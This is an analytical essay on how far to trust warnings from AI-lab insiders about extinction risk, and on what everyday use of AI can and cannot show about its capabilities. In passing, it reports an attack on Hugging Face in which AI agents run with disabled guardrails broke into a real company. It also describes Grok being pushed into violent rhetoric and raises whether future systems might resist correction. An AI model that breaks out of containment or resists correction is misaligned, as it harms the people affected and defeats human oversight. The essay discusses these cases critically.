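Employees sometimes say what they think without the legal review that a prospectus goes through. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press, but that he had heard them "express fear privately".

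In the reply that gave his estimate of over 10 per cent within a decade, Evan Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising such systems, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

If Coxon is right, the pattern is the opposite of what the advertising theory implies, because a company that exaggerated danger for publicity would sound more frightened in public than in private. But his report is hearsay, and in an office where everyone talks about catastrophe, a new colleague may play up his fears to fit in. Marks's remark can also be read two ways. Senior staff know more about unreleased models, but Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, had a large say in who became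 senior.

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was broader than his own experience. In another part of his thread, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He can testify to his colleagues' opinions and the pressure they work under, but he did not claim to have seen a particular hidden danger.

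### What the speakers gave up

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still has shares in OpenAI, although headlines said that he gave up his equity. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, Mills (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. The account is his own, and the value of what he lost is unknown, but someone who wanted fame or money could have waited until November and made the same announcement after the shares vested. Anthropic had already filed its draft prospectus, so employees knew that a listing might be close. His OpenAI shares are a poor reason to doubt his motives, because he accused both companies and a general slowdown would hurt both.

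Daniel Kokotajlo expected to make a larger sacrifice. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it the following month. He could not have counted on that, so his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said later.

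The silence of former employees who signed the terms he refused doesn't show whether they were worried. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and several signed it anonymously. Anonymous signatories can't collect speaking fees or book deals, so they probably didn't sign in the hope of a career as critics.

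OpenAI lost more safety staff in autumn 2026, and the reasons are in dispute. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes him as saying that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni denied an implied accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints OpenAI's full reply, in which the company says that its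 investigation found more than the researchers' letter described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider decide. But whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals may make remaining employees more careful about what they say, so future silence from its safety staff will be less reassuring.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same period and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped write the company's rules for judging whether a model is too risky to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that releasing systems and fixing them afterwards is no longer acceptable, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants. His account is first-hand testimony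 about how carefully OpenAI works, but it does not estimate the chance of extinction.

People who count resignations tend to overlook the different reasons behind them. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July over a contract with the Pentagon, after rallying more than 250 employees behind a petition, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. He does fear uncontrolled AI, but he resigned over what soldiers and police might do with AI that remains under human control. Coxon left over a race between companies and Robinson over a culture of haste. All three departures suggest that people inside the companies take safety seriously enough to change jobs over it, but only some of the departures bear on human extinction.

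### Scientists with no AI company to promote

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has spent his career at a university. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Bengio calls the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In the week of Coxon's resignation, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. But IBTimes Australia also quotes him as saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

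Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio gains from the sale of chatbots, and both say their life's work may prove disastrous, which few scientists would want to say. Bengio does have some stake, since he leads a nonprofit that raises money to develop safer AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, considers the fear overblown. Because the three disagree despite having the same award and similar training, their eminence can't settle the matter.

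Hinton's figure may not be independent of Hubinger's either, because he was endorsing the number, period and outcome that Hubinger had published a day or two earlier. If nobody had mentioned 10 per cent, he might have offered a different figure or none.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys include researchers who have not resigned or appeared on television. The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per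 cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The fullest press account is Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

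These results are hard to explain as marketing. Researchers don't help their employers by answering a survey, and people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found the researchers it surveyed. The answers also came long before the Hugging Face attack and the alarm of September 2026.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10 per cent replied. If researchers who put the chance at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34 per cent of those invited, not 51. For their true share to be as low as one in ten, they would have to have been about nine times as likely to reply. Response bias could easily have made a minority look like a majority, but it would have to be extreme for the worried group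 to be that small. In the 2023 round, Sandkühler and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't reply were.

Selection can greatly affect survey results in this field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure.

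The question's wording matters as much as the sample. "Severe disempowerment" includes a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them, and the question has no time limit. A researcher who answers 10 per cent is therefore not agreeing with Hubinger, who was talking about everyone dying within ten years. Small changes in phrasing also produce strange results. The same respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098.

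IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers another survey, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a bad series of cyberattacks might cause such a loss. The experts disagreed about what to fear most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when each chose three main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could want that because of jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many expect extinction.

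### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists in various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with a financial incentive to persuade each other, but hardly changed their estimates.

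A sceptic can reasonably put weight on the lower figure, since superforecasters have a track record and most AI researchers do not. But that record comes from shorter-term, more ordinary questions, and they did badly on AI in the same tournament. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6 per cent from the AI specialists. AI reached it in July 2025. By spring 2026 the superforecasters had changed their view of the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median date for AI that succeeds at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks as 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. This shows that forecasters can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster.

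Reports of forecasts can also misstate what the forecasters were predicting. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated a finding from a later panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would say that the world most resembled that scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after a critic noticed the error, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

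The best-known estimates of the danger differ in the same way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from insiders, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

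| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams (reported) | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
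| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10 per cent in a decade would be about 1 per cent a year, and Williams's figure would be about 33 per cent a year. The condition Williams attached to his estimate explains some of that gap, and Hubinger gave only a minimum. Even so, estimates from two people with similar jobs and access to similar models differ by a factor of up to thirty, which would be surprising if inside information determined the answer.

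### Why sincere insiders might be wrong

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could have read about in a newspaper. Ball adds that AI specialists often speak beyond their expertise. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which drug developers find hard to believe. Hinton's views on machine consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists.

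Ball is right that judging whether AI could cause extinction involves biology, war and politics, where a programmer has no special authority. His stronger claim, that insiders are less reliable than outsiders, is harder to defend, because employees see unreleased models and so should know more than outsiders about what AI can do. If employees tended to exaggerate, their warnings would deserve less weight, but they still wouldn't be evidence against the danger.

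A related objection is that people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to choose a career reducing it, so the views of safety staff may not be typical. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the three leading companies and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are overrepresented. The objection applies less to Coxon, whose job was training models. But thousands of people work at these companies, and a few would probably resign in alarm even if there were no danger, while journalists rarely write about engineers who are only mildly concerned.

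Many of the witnesses also know each other. Coxon, Kokotajlo, Irving, Paul Christiano and the founders of Anthropic have all worked at OpenAI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. He, Irving and Dario Amodei wrote a paper on AI safety together in 2018. People who share a source add little to one another's testimony, so a list of their names makes the case look stronger than it is. The survey respondents are less closely connected, which is one reason to give their lower risk estimates more weight.

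Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI companies. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. This proves little about his sincerity, since people who want to be heard hire publicists whether or not they are honest. Fame is a better explanation for a resignation on X than for Hubinger's statement, since he kept his job and said publicly that his employer had no plan.

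Ball's last complaint is that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and Big Technology says that a percentage only makes guesswork look mathematical. That is fair, and Hinton nearly concedes it. But by giving a number, Hubinger shows listeners how strongly he holds his belief, which a phrase like "serious risk" would not. People who treat the chance of extinction as zero haven't calculated it either.

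### Where optimists and pessimists part

Sincere and well-informed people disagree widely about AI's risks. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this disagreement in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted.

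Among 7,477 conflicting pairs, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent facts about the present and 11 per cent values. The share for facts was half what the researchers would have expected from how often guests mentioned them. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and broadly agree on what today's systems can do. LeCun expects AI abilities to grow gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, with good AI systems guarding people against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves. He thinks permanent safety would require enormously complex software to run for a century without a single bug, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

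Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and the study measured what they said, which may differ from their real reasons. Language models did the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. The pattern still matters for judging testimony, because employees have the greatest advantage over outsiders on present facts, such as how a new model behaves in testing, and only about a fifth of the basic disagreements concerned present facts. Nobody has yet made the observations that would settle whether a future system would resist correction, or whether people could recover if it did.

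This limits what Hubinger or Coxon can contribute as a witness. They can say with authority what they and their colleagues believe, but they can only forecast, like everyone else, whether AI will kill anyone. Their testimony, together with the shares people gave up and the answers of researchers who have no product to sell, makes it very unlikely that the fear is faked. Employees who have seen something in an unreleased model that would change an optimist's mind can help most by describing it precisely enough for someone outside the company to test.

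## What people can and cannot learn from their own use

Few people will ever work with an unreleased model, but hundreds of millions use released ones, and many sceptics judge the warnings by that experience. They argue, roughly, that the AI they use every day still invents facts, forgets what they asked for and makes mistakes a child would catch. They reason that a system this unreliable couldn't manage a project as long and difficult as destroying humanity, so people who say it might are either selling something or have spent too long talking to one another.

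Some arithmetic supports them. An AI system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. An AI specialist with three decades' experience makes a similar case in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*. He accepts that the best models are impressive at writing, coding and mathematics, but says they still fail at consistent reasoning, long-term planning and getting facts right.

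The argument assumes that the product a person uses shows what the most capable systems can do, and that a system has to be reliable to be dangerous.

### What users see better than the companies do

Users see whether AI is worth its price and the work of checking its output and dealing with its mistakes. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an engineer who built features with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and twice crashed his employer's product. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code looked reasonable but contained faults that were hard to spot, and reading someone else's code is tedious enough that people skip it. A benchmark that records only whether code passes tests would miss most of these problems.

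Ethan Mollick, a business professor, warns in *The twilight of the chatbots* (One Useful Thing) that freely downloadable models don't always perform as well as their benchmark scores suggest. He recommends that people test AI rigorously on work that matters to them. When he asked many models to build an interactive simulation of a harbour changing over time, he found that they differed in design, style and even judgement, qualities that are hard to score.

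Most users also have nothing to gain from selling AI. If a company claimed that its released model could already do a lawyer's whole job, reports from a few thousand lawyers who had found otherwise would be strong evidence against the claim. Warnings are harder to check this way because they usually concern stronger models, longer tasks or people with worse intentions.

### Free products and the best ones

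In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that two groups of people were talking past each other about AI. One group had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the latest models professionally for programming, mathematics and research, where he said progress had been massive. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes his argument.

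Karpathy's example was a set of popular videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode answered badly when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When a user asked when its knowledge ended, it gave April 2024. People reasonably expect voice mode to use OpenAI's best model, so the videos misled them about what that model could do.

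Most users never use that best model. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in eighteen. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* (Eadicicco, 2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. Investors in AI companies also say that paid AI is better, and they want more people to pay for it, but the voice-mode case shows that there is truth in this claim.

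Someone who tried AI in 2024 and gave up on it used a very different product from today's, so that old impression can mislead as much as using a free product can. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it from a single prompt at least half the time. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts that length at four minutes in 2024 and 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR's tasks were too short to measure further progress. Mollick was promoting a book about these changes, but the measurements are METR's.

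### Chatting and delegating

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent works in a loop. Newport describes this loop in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. A program sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation and requests the next step. The program then carries out that step, records what has changed, and sends the model a new request.

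This lets a model correct itself in ways it can't in a single reply. It can run the code it has written, read the error message and try something else. Mollick reports that Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest public models, worked alone for nine hours on complex software that he thinks would have taken a team well over a week. He also describes an Epoch AI experiment in which Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, on a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Such a wide range shows that these comparisons are rough.

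The loop also makes the 100-step plan more likely to succeed. If checking catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls from 1 per cent a step to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37 per cent to 90. Something like this already happens in ordinary programming. Lawson (2026), in *AI tribalism*, writes that Claude Code still makes dumb mistakes, but a second AI tool reviews its work and finds faults he would never have thought of, which Claude then fixes. The gain is smaller if both tools tend to miss the same things. A person who sees only single replies in a chat window sees the error rate before any correction.

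### Models and abilities that the public does not see

Some models reach ordinary users late or never. Axios reports that in July 2026 the public could use Fable, while Anthropic still restricted Mythos, a related but more powerful model, to a small number of trusted organizations. Most people could learn about Mythos only indirectly, for instance from software maintainers who received reports of the flaws it had found. Nautilus' *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse* notes that consumers generally can't use the models that AI engineers worry about most.

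Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that Karpathy returned to the subject in October 2026 and estimated how many people see each kind of AI.

| Contact with AI | Karpathy's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardly any | 6 billion people |
| Occasional use of free tools for search, writing and similar tasks | 1 to 2 billion |
| Professional use of the best released models, mainly in programming and mathematics | 20 million |
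| Access to the most advanced systems inside the laboratories | 5,000 |

These are his own rough guesses, but the larger ones have some support. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, cites a Microsoft report that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly a billion people. Nobody seems to have checked the figure of 5,000. Karpathy also had a stake by then, since in May he had joined the Anthropic team that trains new models.

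A sceptic may object that "you would agree if you could see what we see" is a very convenient argument, and would be right. A company that asks the public to believe in abilities it won't show anyone may be honest, but it could just as easily make the same claim if the abilities didn't exist. Users can't refute the claim from ordinary experience, but it doesn't deserve belief until outsiders have tested the model.

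Safeguards can hide a public model's abilities from its users. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, as The Free Press Journal reported in September 2026. A refusal looks the same to the user whether or not the model could have done what was asked. L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column by a sceptic about extinction, points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the guardrails that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Customers who use OpenAI's guarded products are therefore unlikely to see anything similar.

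Asking a chatbot about its intentions is no better a test. Nautilus describes an exchange in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, first said it had no desire to kill anyone. When the user told it to argue against its own answer and then to be even harsher, Grok described turning children into "coolant slurry". Claude gave the magazine a measured summary of both sides of the debate. The two answers reflect what the users asked for and how each company trained its chatbot, and they provide almost no evidence of what either system could do.

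### Why a model can fail an easy question and solve a hard one

A mistake on an easy task is much weaker evidence that harder work is out of reach for an AI than for a person, because companies can train some AI abilities far more effectively than others. People naturally make this inference because a student who can't add fractions almost certainly can't do calculus.

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check each attempt. This works well for code, which can be tested, and for many mathematical problems. A program can't check as easily whether advice is wise or an essay is good. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, another Chinese account of Karpathy's posts, reports his view that companies also put more work into software and cybersecurity for businesses because these earn more than casual conversation. Even people who pay $200 a month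 see less improvement in search, writing and advice. Mollick still found AI quite bad at long pieces of writing in late 2026, although it had gone from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems.

This unevenness weakens the sceptic's inference more for some warnings than for others. A cyberattack resembles the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't and can try again at once. A model's blunder about a car wash is therefore very weak evidence about its skill at hacking. Extinction would probably require many things that are slow and expensive to practise, such as making weapons work outside a computer or keeping power stations running without people. Researchers at RAND, whose work the L.A. Times column describes, studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They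 could not rule any of them out, but thought each would require human action and face significant obstacles. AI's weakness outside code and mathematics is a fair reason to doubt that it could do all this soon, and its success in mathematics does little to remove that doubt.

### Dangerous without being reliable

Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) starts from the same errors as the sceptics but concludes that they make AI dangerous. It describes a con artist who claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers and had spread the claim all over the internet. When victims looked him up, AI in a search engine confirmed his story. The article warns that institutions are letting such systems make consequential decisions. If the L.A. Times column is right, trusting a wrong answer had far worse results at the start of the Iran war, when the American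 military relied on AI in choosing a primary school as a target and the bombing killed as many as 180 people.

Unreliable tools can also be useful to attackers, who can ignore failed attempts. If a hacking agent succeeds against one target in ten, and its owner can try twenty targets at little expense, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent (assuming the attempts are independent). Users judge AI by its average performance because they have to deal with its failures.

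A chatbot's everyday mistakes support the sceptic's view, but only weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released chatbot would make simple mistakes 95 per cent of the time if its maker had no dangerous system, and 80 per cent of the time if it did. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous system existed should lower that to 46 per cent after seeing the mistakes.

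### Three thousand harmless sessions

A more careful sceptic might leave mistakes aside and say that AI has never done anything harmful in their years of using it. Statisticians have a simple rule for what such a record can show.

Suppose that every session has the same small probability *p* of a harmful act, and that sessions are independent of one another. The probability of *n* harmless sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent, since at any higher rate such a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and the bound is:

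highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Someone who has used AI ten times a day for 300 days has had 3,000 sessions. If none was harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions is 0.1 per cent. That helps the user decide whether to trust AI with everyday tasks such as email. But if the same bound applied to everyone, a billion sessions, which ChatGPT's users probably have in about a week, could include up to a million harmful ones. The user's record is equally consistent with there being none.

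The assumptions also fail in ways that make the record less informative. One person's sessions resemble one another because she brings similar tasks to a similar product with the same safeguards. If harmful behaviour depends entirely on the setting, her 3,000 sessions in one setting count as a single trial. At the same level of confidence, they can rule out only that more than 95 per cent of settings would trigger it. The company may also replace the model next month, which would make her old sessions a poor guide to new ones. And she may not notice a harmful act, such as a security hole in code that seems to work.

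She also can't learn anything from her own sessions about users who want to do harm. If one in a million ChatGPT users did, there would be about 900 of them each week, and she could use the product all her life without seeing any sign of them.

Newport has much better evidence for the sceptics. He points out that millions of software developers use coding agents every day without worrying that the agents will go rogue, and he cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of its coding agents' activity that found no high-severity incidents. If the scan covered 30 million records, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents is one in ten million, or 100 in a billion sessions. If it could recognize only half of them, the bound doubles. OpenAI was checking its own product, but the scan is still a far stronger reason for confidence in ordinary coding agents than anyone's personal record.

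What people learn from their own use doesn't extend to agents in other settings, as Newport's own account of Hugging Face shows. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will finish the course. The safety record of ordinary cars would do little to reassure the other drivers.

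### How insiders and heavy users can mislead themselves

People who work with AI all day have their own reasons to misjudge it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to the L.A. Times column, even test subjects who knew they were talking to a machine thought it displayed human emotions. Today's models are far more fluent. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Prospect that connecting consciousness with language and intelligence makes people more likely to see it where it doesn't exist.

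The field's vocabulary encourages this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has followed AI for more than forty years, objects to stories in which "rogue agents" escape from cages and scheme together, because they distract from the people who failed to make the tests safe. Ball makes a similar complaint about an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, which described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters". These objections are fair, but they concern the agents' minds and the company's responsibility, and they don't change the fact that the agents broke into a real company.

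Programmers who use AI mainly for code also see it at its best, because training has improved it most in that area. A user of the free voice mode saw it near its worst. Either can wrongly assume that its other abilities are similar. One reader answered Newport's essay on superintelligence by saying that narrow superhuman performance already exists, that he uses it every day, and that superintelligence seems "pretty inevitable". His daily use is good evidence that narrow superhuman performance exists, but poor evidence that superintelligence is coming.

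People can draw false conclusions from heavy use of AI, even about coding. In the blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a programmer named Dave compares AI tools to rewards that arrive unpredictably, which are known to make people superstitious. A user adds a sentence to a prompt, gets a better result and credits the sentence, when the cause was often chance or some other small change. People can even misjudge how much time AI saves them.

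Enthusiasts are not always reliable reporters either. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published a widely read essay claiming that AI could build and test whole apps from a plain-English description. Eadicicco notes that he was vague about which model and what kind of app he meant. She also notes that in 2024 researchers accused him of exaggerating how good his company's model was, for which he apologized. He later told her that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and was building an app of "medium to high complexity".

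Insiders at the laboratories can see that agents work fast, but may not know how much of the output is right, because there is more than anyone can read. Karpathy says that people struggle to review what thousands of agents produce together, and that mathematicians may be studying OpenAI's 722 AI-written manuscripts for a while. Excitement also grows when remarks are retold. The headline in 华尔街见闻 says that only 5,000 people know how terrifying AI is, whereas the remarks Business Today quotes describe a "weirdness" and the "vertigo" of rapid progress.

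### Practitioners who changed their minds

Karpathy himself had been sceptical a year earlier. In October 2025 he said that "the models are not there", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* He also said agents "just don't work" and thought they might need a decade of improvement, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

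In November he was still writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand and leaving 20 per cent to agents. In December the proportions reversed. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March he had almost stopped writing code himself. He still found that the agents made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, so he advised people with important code to "watch them like a hawk". He changed his mind months before he joined Anthropic, so a job there can't explain the change.

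Other programmers describe the same winter similarly. In January 2025, Lawson thought of AI models as "amusing toys", partly because the people promoting them had previously promoted cryptocurrency. A year later, Claude Code was writing about 90 per cent of his code. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) says he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. Willison collects such accounts, including one by Max Woolf, a sceptic who began with small scripts for gathering information about YouTube videos and went on to much more ambitious projects.

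These people did different work, had no common employer, and in several cases had been publicly doubtful, so their accounts together are strong evidence that coding agents improved greatly around November 2025. But Willison describes these posts as a genre, and a programmer who tried the new tools and was unimpressed had less reason to publish anything. Newport's engineer became more doubtful after the two crashes. He still considered the tools useful, but thought they encouraged laziness.

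Almost all of these changes of mind were about usefulness. Lawson says he can now imagine a monstrous machine assembled from cooperating agents, but he expects it to produce working code. Karpathy comes closer to the subject of the warnings when he says that people who use the best agents professionally take the consequences for cybersecurity more seriously. Someone who learns that an agent can restructure a whole program has good reason to believe it could also find the program's weaknesses, but that experience doesn't show whether AI could cause human extinction.

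Newport became more alarmed without becoming more impressed by the technology. He thinks superintelligence is far off, if it is possible at all, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But talking to people connected with the companies convinced him that their belief in superintelligence leads them to take reckless risks, and he now wants the government to intervene. None of these writers says that using AI made him less afraid of catastrophe. That may be because use seldom has this effect, or because the people it reassures don't write essays about it.

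### What use can test

Personal use is therefore very good evidence on some claims and almost worthless on others.

| Claim | Can a user test it? |
|---|---|
| A released model is reliable enough for a particular job | Yes, by repeated trials with answers the user can check |
| Agents can finish large software projects with little help | Yes, with a strong agent, a suitable project and the skill to judge the result |
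| A released model could help a criminal break into networks | Hardly, because safeguards hide the ability and a real test may be illegal |
| An unreleased model is much more capable | No |
| A released model does serious harm once in a million sessions | No, since even a clean record would need about three million similar sessions |
| AI could escape human control and kill everyone | No |

Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND, says that every forecast of extinction by AI includes crucial assumptions that nobody can test. Using the products more won't help forecasters or their critics test those assumptions.

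A sceptic can still make his own experience much more informative. Karpathy advises bringing a large, difficult problem that one cares about, because a question with a one-paragraph answer can't show what a model can do. The sceptic should choose work he knows well enough to judge, give it to one of the strongest agents he can get, and write down beforehand what he expects to happen. He should try several tasks, since a single success or failure may be luck, and repeat them when a new model appears. In early 2026 Anthropic's agent for general office work, Claude Cowork, came with a $20-a-month subscription. If the agent still did the work badly after a fair trial, he would have good reason to doubt the more extravagant claims about his profession.

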